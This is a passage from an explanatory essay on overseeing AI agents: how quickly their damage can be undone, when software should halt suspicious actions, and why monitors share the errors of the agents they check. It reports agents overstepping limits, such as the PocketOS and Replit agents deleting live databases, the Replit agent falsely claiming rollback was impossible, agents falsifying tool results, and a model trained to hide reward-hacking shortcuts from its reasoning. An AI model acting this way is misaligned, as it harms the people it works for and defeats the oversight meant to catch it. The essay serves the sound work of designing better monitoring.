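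If a program failed the test, the regulator would then have to decide what to do. Antitrust law has traditionally treated agreement or communication between competitors as the violation, and the programs in these simulations neither agreed nor communicated. Lawmakers could settle the response in advance, for instance by letting regulators order a firm to retrain a program that fails the test, even if they can't prove that anyone intended the result.

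## Can damage be undone as fast as it is found?

A regulator that discovers past market manipulation can fine the trader, but it can't rerun the trades at fair prices. Companies that run AI agents face the same problem. When an agent does harm, its owner can stop it from doing more, restore what it changed, or compensate the people it harmed. Software can often stop an agent in seconds, but restoring what it changed takes as long as the copying, checking and travel involved, and compensation may require a court case.

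### What an owner can put back

How much an owner can restore depends mostly on what the agent did:

| Action | What restoring requires | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a file that has saved versions | Choosing an earlier version | Usually nothing |
| Deleting a database that has a separate backup | Copying the backup and checking it | Changes since the last backup |
| Deleting a database and its only backups | Rebuilding records from emails, payments and so on | Anything recorded nowhere else |
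| Leaking a password | Replacing it everywhere | Whatever a thief reached first |
| Sending a payment | Help from the bank or the recipient | Money the recipient has moved on |
| Leaking a medical record | Impossible | The patient's privacy |
| Giving a patient the wrong dose | Treatment, if it works | The patient's health |

Suppose an agent at a clinic emails one patient's records to a stranger. For that patient, a monitor that detects the email after one second is hardly better than one that takes a day, because the stranger already has the records. A monitor that held the email for a minute to check it before sending would be far more useful, provided it judged correctly. Fast detection still matters if the agent repeats the mistake. An agent that sent one such email a minute, each about a different patient, would expose 1,440 patients' records before a monitor that takes a day detected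 the first email.

A leaked password or fraudulent payment may not cause harm immediately. A company that replaces a leaked password before anyone uses it loses only the time spent replacing it. A bank can cancel a payment that is waiting for the evening batch, but once the money reaches a fraudster's account, it may be gone within minutes.

### A faulty update on 8.5 million computers

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a monitoring program that runs on customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent Windows machines a file meant to collect telemetry on new attack techniques, but the file made them crash. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that the company withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later. By then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike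 outage* (2024).

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. Many of those crashed at every startup before they could download the correction. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to work with customers, and its *KB5042429* describes a tool that automated the repair. But the tool ran from boot media, such as a USB stick, so someone usually had to go to each physical machine.

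CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by the end of 24 July, nearly six days after the release, and about 99% by 29 July. Getting to 97% took over 100 times as long as withdrawing the file. The percentages overstate the recovery because they include computers that never crashed. If half of the sensors had gone down, 97% online would mean that 6% of the crashed computers were still down.

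Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, according to a securities filing reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024). Its staff reset 40,000 servers by hand, but the outage had also disrupted the system that matches crews to flights (WGLT, 2024), and repairing the servers did not by itself return pilots to the right cities. *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say* (Rogelberg, 2024) describes how United and American recovered faster from the same faulty CrowdStrike file. Recovery time therefore depended on the victim as well as the fault. Delta's chief executive blamed the airline's heavy reliance on both CrowdStrike and Microsoft, though he was seeking compensation at the time.

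CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, but sent files like this one to everyone at once so that it could respond to new threats quickly. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file made the program read a 21st input when it had only 20. An automatic check approved the file because the check was also written as if there were 21.

If computers received the file at a steady rate, about 109,000 crashed each minute. Withdrawing it after ten minutes would still have left about 1.1 million computers to repair. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the machines first and waited to see what happened, it would have left about 85,000 to repair, even if it had needed the full 78 minutes to notice the crashes.

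### Two deleted databases

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a credential failed. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live customer database, and the agent deleted it using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

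In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how an agent deleted the company's production data in nine seconds. The deletion included the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had already finished. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

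Railway did have another copy. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company keeps off-site backups for disasters, but the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway restored the data on Sunday, 30 minutes after its chief executive and Crane connected. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Most of the delay came before the half-hour restoration, because it took about two days to establish that the data could be recovered.

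Another Railway customer seems to have permanently lost data 11 days earlier, on 13 April, after deleting the wrong volume with the same command. The customer asked for help in a public thread, *Postgress volume lost*, and a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The thread records no recovery. If Railway's disaster backups covered every customer, as Abdelwahab's account implies, the employee may not have known that the backups could help.

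In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him, falsely, that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. LatestLY reproduces Lemkin's post that "the rollback did work", which is dated 18 July, as is his first report of the deletion. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, and that Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones and improving its rollback system. The Stack quotes documentation stating that rollback covered database changes, so Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim.

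At PocketOS and Replit, people believed for a time that data was gone when it was not. Practicing a restoration beforehand probably would have corrected both beliefs, but a faster monitor would not have. Practice would also reveal the opposite, more dangerous mistake of relying on backups that don't work.

Mandiant reports that in 2025 ransomware groups increasingly attacked the systems victims would need for recovery. They deleted backups from cloud storage and encrypted the storage that virtual computers run on, which disables all of those computers at once. The victim then has to pay or rebuild. A company that notices an intruder an hour late might need a day to restore its systems from safe backups, but months to rebuild them if the intruder spent that hour deleting the backups.

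### When the rollback needs the thing that broke

Public outage reports make automatic rollback look less effective than it is, because a rollback that works immediately usually leaves no outage to report. Microsoft says it has long used machine learning to stop or reverse faulty software releases in its Azure cloud, but timelines of those successes are rarely published.

Google's recovery from its June 2025 outage was close to a successful quick undo, although engineers had to start it. A fault in the software that checks requests to Google's cloud services caused crashes around the world. Google's timeline, quoted in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough* (Congdon, 2025), shows that staff were working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had built an off-switch for the faulty function in advance, which was ready to send out after about 25 minutes and in place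 everywhere after 40. Most services then recovered, but ilert reports that one large region took about three hours, partly because many repeated requests overloaded it.

Microsoft's Azure outage of 23 July 2026 went worse. An automatic system detected that network devices had failed and tried several times to return them to an earlier state. But it had to reach them through the data centre connection that had gone down, according to Microsoft's account in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026). A faster rollback system would have failed for the same reason. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a similar weakness because its engineers reached their repair tools through its own network. It has since built backup routes to 18 key services and had more than 200 staff practise using them.

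Reversing a change may stop further damage without repairing the damage already done. On 20 February 2026, a faulty program at Cloudflare began withdrawing blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked the company to manage, which cut those customers off. Engineers reversed the change, but the program had already withdrawn about 1,100 blocks. The incident lasted six hours and seven minutes, most of it spent restoring the blocks (Cloudflare, 2026). The program was part of an effort to replace a risky manual task with safer automation (Surfing Complexity, *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, 2026).

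### When should a machine stop activity by itself?

Since restoring is slow or impossible in so many cases, there is a strong reason to let software stop suspicious activity without waiting for a person. But most alerts are false, and needless stops do harm too. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, L the harm that stopping would avoid, and C the cost of a needless stop. If the software lets the activity continue, the expected loss is pL. If it stops the activity, the expected loss is (1 − p)C. It should therefore stop when:

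pL > (1 − p)C

Suppose a needless stop costs $100 and p is 2%, which is the share of flags from Claude Code's auto mode that would be real if 100 in a million actions were harmful.

| Harm avoided (L) | Expected loss if activity continues | Expected loss if software stops it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (1,000 times C) | $2,000 | $98 | Stop |
| $1,000 (10 times C) | $20 | $98 | Continue |

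With the larger L, stopping is the better choice even though 98 of every 100 stops are needless, because the expected loss from continuing is 20 times the expected loss from stopping. The two expected losses are equal when L is 49 times C, or $4,900.

The numbers need to be precise only when the decision is close. If L is 1,000 times C, stopping is right unless p is below about 0.1%. If L is only ten times C, stopping is right once p exceeds 9%, which could happen quickly. If harmful actions became ten times as common, 17% of auto mode's flags would be real. The software should then stop activity that it should have allowed the week before, so a fixed threshold would be wrong in one of those weeks.

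People can easily overestimate L by counting all the harm an incident causes instead of the harm that stopping can still avoid. Ten seconds into the PocketOS deletion, stopping that command would have avoided nothing. Good backups also reduce L, because stopping then spares the company only a restoration, not a permanent loss. A company may also underestimate L because it has never had a disaster. If one real alert in 1,000 leads to a $50 million loss, those losses add $50,000 to the average L, but the company could go years without one.

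C is often easier to change than p. Suppose the software holds the activity for five minutes while a person checks it, instead of ending it, and the wait costs $1. The expected cost of a needless hold is then 98 cents, while the expected loss from letting the activity continue, with L at $1,000, is $20. Holding is clearly worthwhile if the person judges correctly. OpenAI's 30-minute rule also relies on the low cost of pausing an evaluation.

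Pausing a software release also usually does little harm, yet companies have often left it to people. In 2016, Google tried a network change at one site first, and the trial produced a warning. The Register's *Google's crash canaries' muted chirping led to load balancer brownout* (2016) reports that the warning was too vague for the engineer on duty to halt the release, and that the fault spread. By the formula, even a vague warning would have justified a pause, because a short delay does much less harm than an outage. On 30 September 2026, monitoring at Microsoft detected failing network connections at 20:43 UTC, but according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*, engineers did not pause further updates to the affected equipment until 21:45. Software could have paused them at the first alert, before anybody knew whether the updates had caused the failures.

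The formula treats each alert separately, but staff remember recent ones. Suppose a system produces 1,000 alerts a year, of which 20 are real, and stops the activity every time. If staff switch the system off after 100 needless stops, it lasts about five weeks and catches two real cases. A system with a higher threshold for stopping activity might catch 14 of the 20 real cases, with 80 needless stops. It would stay on all year and catch seven times as many real cases. So C should include the chance that a needless stop leads someone to disable the system. An attacker who learned what triggers a stop could also cause needless ones to disrupt the company or get the system switched off.

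### Designs that leave more time

An owner can also arrange for harm to happen more slowly, so that the existing monitors and staff have time to respond.

**Staged release** means sending a change to a small group first and extending it only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike adopted it for its detection files after the 2024 outage and let customers control when they receive them. A bad Amazon release in February 2026 took about 12 hours to roll out, as quoted in Outage Roundup (2026), so it affected only some customers before staff noticed. Cloudflare now releases most settings in stages and reverses them automatically if monitoring detects a problem.

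Releasing changes in stages also delays the useful ones. Cloudflare had described its old system's ability to change the whole network's behaviour in seconds as a feature, but two faulty changes in late 2025 spread just as fast. The second caused a 25-minute outage for customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves, according to Cloudflare (2025). If CrowdStrike took 12 hours to send out protection against a new attack, the last customers would wait about 25 times the average breakout time. An emergency route for urgent changes would avoid this delay, but faulty changes could go out that way too. Staging also puts the risk on whoever gets a change first, and for one of its services Cloudflare starts with customers who don't pay.

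**Spending and rate limits**, like the limits on trading firms, should match how often somebody checks. If a company can bear a loss of $2,000 and reviews payments every eight hours, it can let its agents spend $250 an hour. The limit has to cover all the agents together, because 40 agents with a limit of $250 each could spend $80,000 between reviews. A similar limit would have helped Cloudflare in February 2026. ilert lists a lack of safeguards against large-scale deletion among the causes. According to its timeline, the withdrawals started at 17:56 and Cloudflare's staff got involved at 18:13. A limit of ten withdrawals a minute would have kept the total to 170 blocks by then. But it would also make a customer who urgently needed 1,000 blocks withdrawn wait an hour and 40 minutes.

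**Delayed deletion** hides data at once but keeps it for a while before erasing it. When a customer deleted a volume through Railway's website, Railway already kept the data for 48 hours and emailed the customer a link to restore it. The PocketOS agent used an older route that had no delay, though Railway has since added the delay there. Crane would have needed only ten minutes. The company has to pay for the extra storage, and customers who want sensitive data gone immediately have to wait. The delay also fails if nobody notices the deletion within 48 hours, or if the agent can use another command to erase the data for good.

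**Backups the agent cannot reach** protect data even when the agent has full control of the main system. Mandiant advises companies to keep backups in immutable storage, where nobody can change or delete them for a set period, and to manage them with separate accounts. UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, had copies elsewhere when Google Cloud deleted its systems by mistake in 2024. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* credits the fund for keeping those copies, but notes that members could not see their balances for a few weeks.

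Separate copies cost money, and immutable ones make it harder to erase a customer's data on request. Restoring from a backup also loses any work done since it was made. A company that backs up once a day loses half a day's work on average, while one that backs up every hour loses half an hour's but has more copies to store and check. A company may also need old copies, because a recent backup may contain the intruder's programs. As with logs, a company that keeps backups for only 90 days may have no copy from before a spy broke in.

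## When does a monitor miss what the monitored system misses?

A monitor's average miss rate in testing can be much lower than its miss rate on the mistakes that a company's own agents make, which is the rate that matters once the monitor is in use. Suppose the retailer tests a monitor on 100 harmful actions. Ninety are blatant, such as copying stored passwords, and the monitor misses one of them. The other ten come from an agent misreading an instruction, and the monitor misses six. The average miss rate is 7%. But if the retailer's agents never steal passwords and often misread instructions, the monitor will miss about 60% of the harm they do. Auto mode had a smaller gap in March, when it missed 5.7% of synthetic data leaks but 17% of real overreach.

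The risk is greatest when the agent and the monitor find the same cases hard. Suppose an agent wrongly judges a share *p* of risky actions to be fine, and a monitor makes the same kind of mistake equally often. Let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The share of actions that both get wrong is:

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

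With *p* at 10%, this gives:

| Correlation (ρ) | Actions both get wrong | Share of the agent's mistakes that the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The monitor's average miss rate is 10% in every row, so testing the monitor without the agent wouldn't reveal the differences between them. Correlation also matters more as systems improve. With a correlation of 0.5, joint mistakes are 5.5 times as common as they would be under independence when *p* is 10%, and about 50 times as common when *p* is 1%.

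### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers were arguing about this by the late 1970s, when some of them proposed N-version programming. In this approach, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the versions vote on each answer. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, a majority of the versions will rarely be wrong at once. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its wing flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed.

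*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs make unrelated mistakes. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Programs that passed 200 trial inputs then ran on a million random ones, and Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

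The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and on average a program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

People who work separately still find the same parts of a problem difficult. In a preliminary analysis, every fault that the students' programs shared turned up at both universities, so the students had not copied from each other. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer once a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line and forgot that the angle between them could be either 0 or 180 degrees.

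Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the problem was too small, that the student programmers had worked casually, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the test. About five years after the first results, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They also pointed out that the critics' newer experiment had counted identical faults without testing whether programs failed on the same inputs. Programs with different faults can still fail on the same input if that input is hard to handle.

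By then a NASA-led project with 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, had also found that failures were not independent. That makes it hard to blame the result on careless students. The finding doesn't show how strong the correlation is in other software, and Knight and Leveson limited their own conclusion to the problem they had studied. Lyu, who had been one of the critics, still described the correlation of faults as debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, written with Cai and Vouk in 2005.

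The experiment also showed that voting among three of the programs made failures about 17 times rarer, reducing them from 700 inputs in a million for a single program to about 40. However, the programs' individual failure rates imply that the vote would have failed on only about one input in a million if the programs had failed independently, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 40. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify the assumption for software that lives depend on. The usual standard for critical aircraft systems is one failure in a billion hours, and a single test machine would take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure at that rate.

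### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Language models have made it cheap to write separate versions of a program, which used to be expensive, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the approach again. A company that has one model monitor another is similarly betting that the two will make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

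| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

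These percentages are not miss rates, because they leave out how often both models are wrong. Suppose a monitor has no answer key and would also answer incorrectly on 30% of the questions the agent gets wrong. If it would choose the agent's wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, it will approve 18% of the agent's mistakes. Some of the agreement may come from errors in the answer keys or from wrong options that the question writers made tempting.

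Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. Their measure is:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. Two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is about 0.28. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and its cause is still unclear.

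In a second experiment, nine models graded free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, a grader from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

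Most of these models are now old, but 2026 studies also find a large overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. A correlation between the sizes of forecasting errors also can't be used directly in the formula for missed actions.

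### Is checking easier than doing?

A monitor only has to decide whether the action an agent has chosen is acceptable. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, found that GPT-4o could effectively monitor a stronger model, o3-mini, for cheating on coding tasks by reading its written reasoning. A model that could not write the program may still recognise a plan to fake the test results. It also helps that the monitor has not spent an hour working towards the agent's conclusion.

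Checking is easier than doing the task only if the monitor has something to check against. The judges in the study by Goel and colleagues had to work out each answer, so marking an answer was about as hard as producing one. The retailer's monitor would be in much the same position if it saw only the engineer's instruction and the deletion command. Even a weak monitor would probably flag the deletion if it could also see that most of the 400,000 accounts belonged to customers who had paid for furniture.

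A monitor is more likely to miss problems when it judges its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten recent models on code changes, computer use and leaks of confidential information. Each model rated the same action in a fresh conversation and in one where it appeared to have just taken that action itself. Models often rated the action more favorably in the second case. They rated a correct code change above an incorrect one 99% of the time when another model had written the code, but 89% of the time when they had just written it themselves. They rated a few computer actions 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when they appeared to have just taken those actions.

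Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The leniency came mainly from where the code appeared in the conversation, and extra reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Developers can avoid most of the problem by starting a new conversation for each check, as auto mode does by using a separate classifier. The tests were simple and didn't cover long tasks, but they show how a standard evaluation can mislead. A company that tested its monitor on stored examples from other models would measure 99% and then get 89% in use.

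Starting a new conversation removes this leniency, but it doesn't correct any misunderstanding that the agent and the monitor share. A company would most want to know ρ for an agent and its monitor during real work, but none of these studies measures it.

### When both rely on the same false information

A monitor can also reason correctly from a false premise. Suppose an out-of-date page on the retailer's internal website says that any account without an order in the past year is a test account. The agent reads the page and starts deleting customers' accounts, and the monitor approves because it has read the same page. For this mistake, the correlation between the agent's errors and the monitor's is close to 1, and a more capable monitor would not help unless it treated the page as possibly wrong.

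Ordinary software has the same weakness. In 2024, CrowdStrike's automatic check approved a faulty file because both relied on the same wrong assumption. Hiding the agent's sources from the monitor would prevent some shared errors, but would also hide facts the monitor needs.

### Training that hides the evidence

Developers train models partly by rewarding good results, and models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task. Developers can catch shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning, which often describes them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a small training run, separate from any product's training, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning as well.

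According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that kept the reasoning hidden from the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

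Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training and 1,260 at the end, a rise of 26%. A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would have found 888 at the start and 801 at the end. The number it found would have fallen by 10%, even though it made no errors of judgement, because the model stopped writing down much of the evidence. This is one small run, and it does not show how fast the same thing would happen in a large one. But it matters for OpenAI's plan to page staff when a reasoning monitor finds something concerning, because that plan works only while agents keep writing such things down.

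### Agents that leave the checking to each other

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, where each agent could in principle monitor the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The program could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

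A single agent usually protected patients better than a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other recent models, but only one and five points for the two least capable.

Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it was missing sick patients, or fix the problem if they did notice. Across models, the average gap was 24 points. It shrank to four points once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. This is consistent with each agent leaving safety to the others, but does not prove it, partly because the AI model that labelled these behaviours had access to the outcome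 of each run. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Agents reviewing each other's work did not reliably help in either task, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Results were much better when one agent was responsible for overall safety and could change anyone's code, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements first. So the same model could find the problems when checking for them was clearly its job. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

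Agents can also copy each other, as those at OpenAI did when they reused keys and code that earlier agents had left. This could raise ρ after a system goes into use. Ten agents that make unrelated mistakes in separate tests might make the same one when they work together, if the first one's shortcut succeeds and the others copy it. A monitor that sees what other monitors have let through might also become more lenient, so a company could reduce that risk by keeping those decisions from it.

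### Making the monitor's mistakes different

A monitor can be useful without being independent. If *p* is 10% and ρ is 0.5, the monitor still stops 45% of the agent's mistakes, but the company should not plan as if it stopped 90%.

**A model from another developer** is the most obvious way to get different mistakes. It should avoid most of the leniency that models show towards their own work, because that leniency was much weaker or absent when they judged another model's actions. It helps less with misconceptions that models share. In the data that Kim and colleagues analysed, sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by about seven percentage points on one leaderboard and two on the other, but most of the agreement remained when the developers differed.

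Adding more models and taking a vote can even make things worse. On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote often overruled a model that had the right answer. A company can instead stop an action if any monitor flags it. With two monitors at a *p* of 10% and a ρ of 0.5, 5.5% of harmful actions get past both, compared with 10% for one monitor, but the false alarm rate could double. Some mistakes are common to every model available. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of about 12,000.

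**Simple fixed rules** have different weaknesses from language models. A rule that blocks the deletion of any account with a paid order doesn't depend on interpreting "inactive test accounts" correctly. But it would also block some deletions that customers had asked for, and it protects only against harm that somebody anticipated. The person who writes the rule may also share a mistaken assumption with the person who wrote the instruction, as happened at CrowdStrike.

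**Evidence that does not come from the agent** helps any kind of monitor. If a payment agent says it paid one invoice, the bank's records will show whether it paid three. Some agents in the OpenAI incident falsified tool results, and a monitor that relied on those results could have been wrong however well it reasoned. The independent source also has to be complete. Even two excellent surveillance programs would have missed the orders that JPMorgan's data feeds left out.

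**People who check a random sample** of approved actions can find mistakes that every model makes, and they can also estimate the miss rate on the company's own work. If harmful actions make up a share *h* of those the monitor approved, and the reviewer recognises every one, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is:

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If a shared blind spot makes 1% of approved actions harmful, a random sample of 300 approved actions has a 95% chance of revealing it. If only 17 in a million are harmful, the chance falls to 0.5%. Random sampling can therefore find common mistakes but will probably miss rare disasters. To find those, reviewers would do better to concentrate on actions that are hard to undo or that two different monitors disagreed about.

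Reviewers also need to see what an action did, not just the command that ran. At the retailer, seeing 20 of the deleted accounts with their order histories would be enough.
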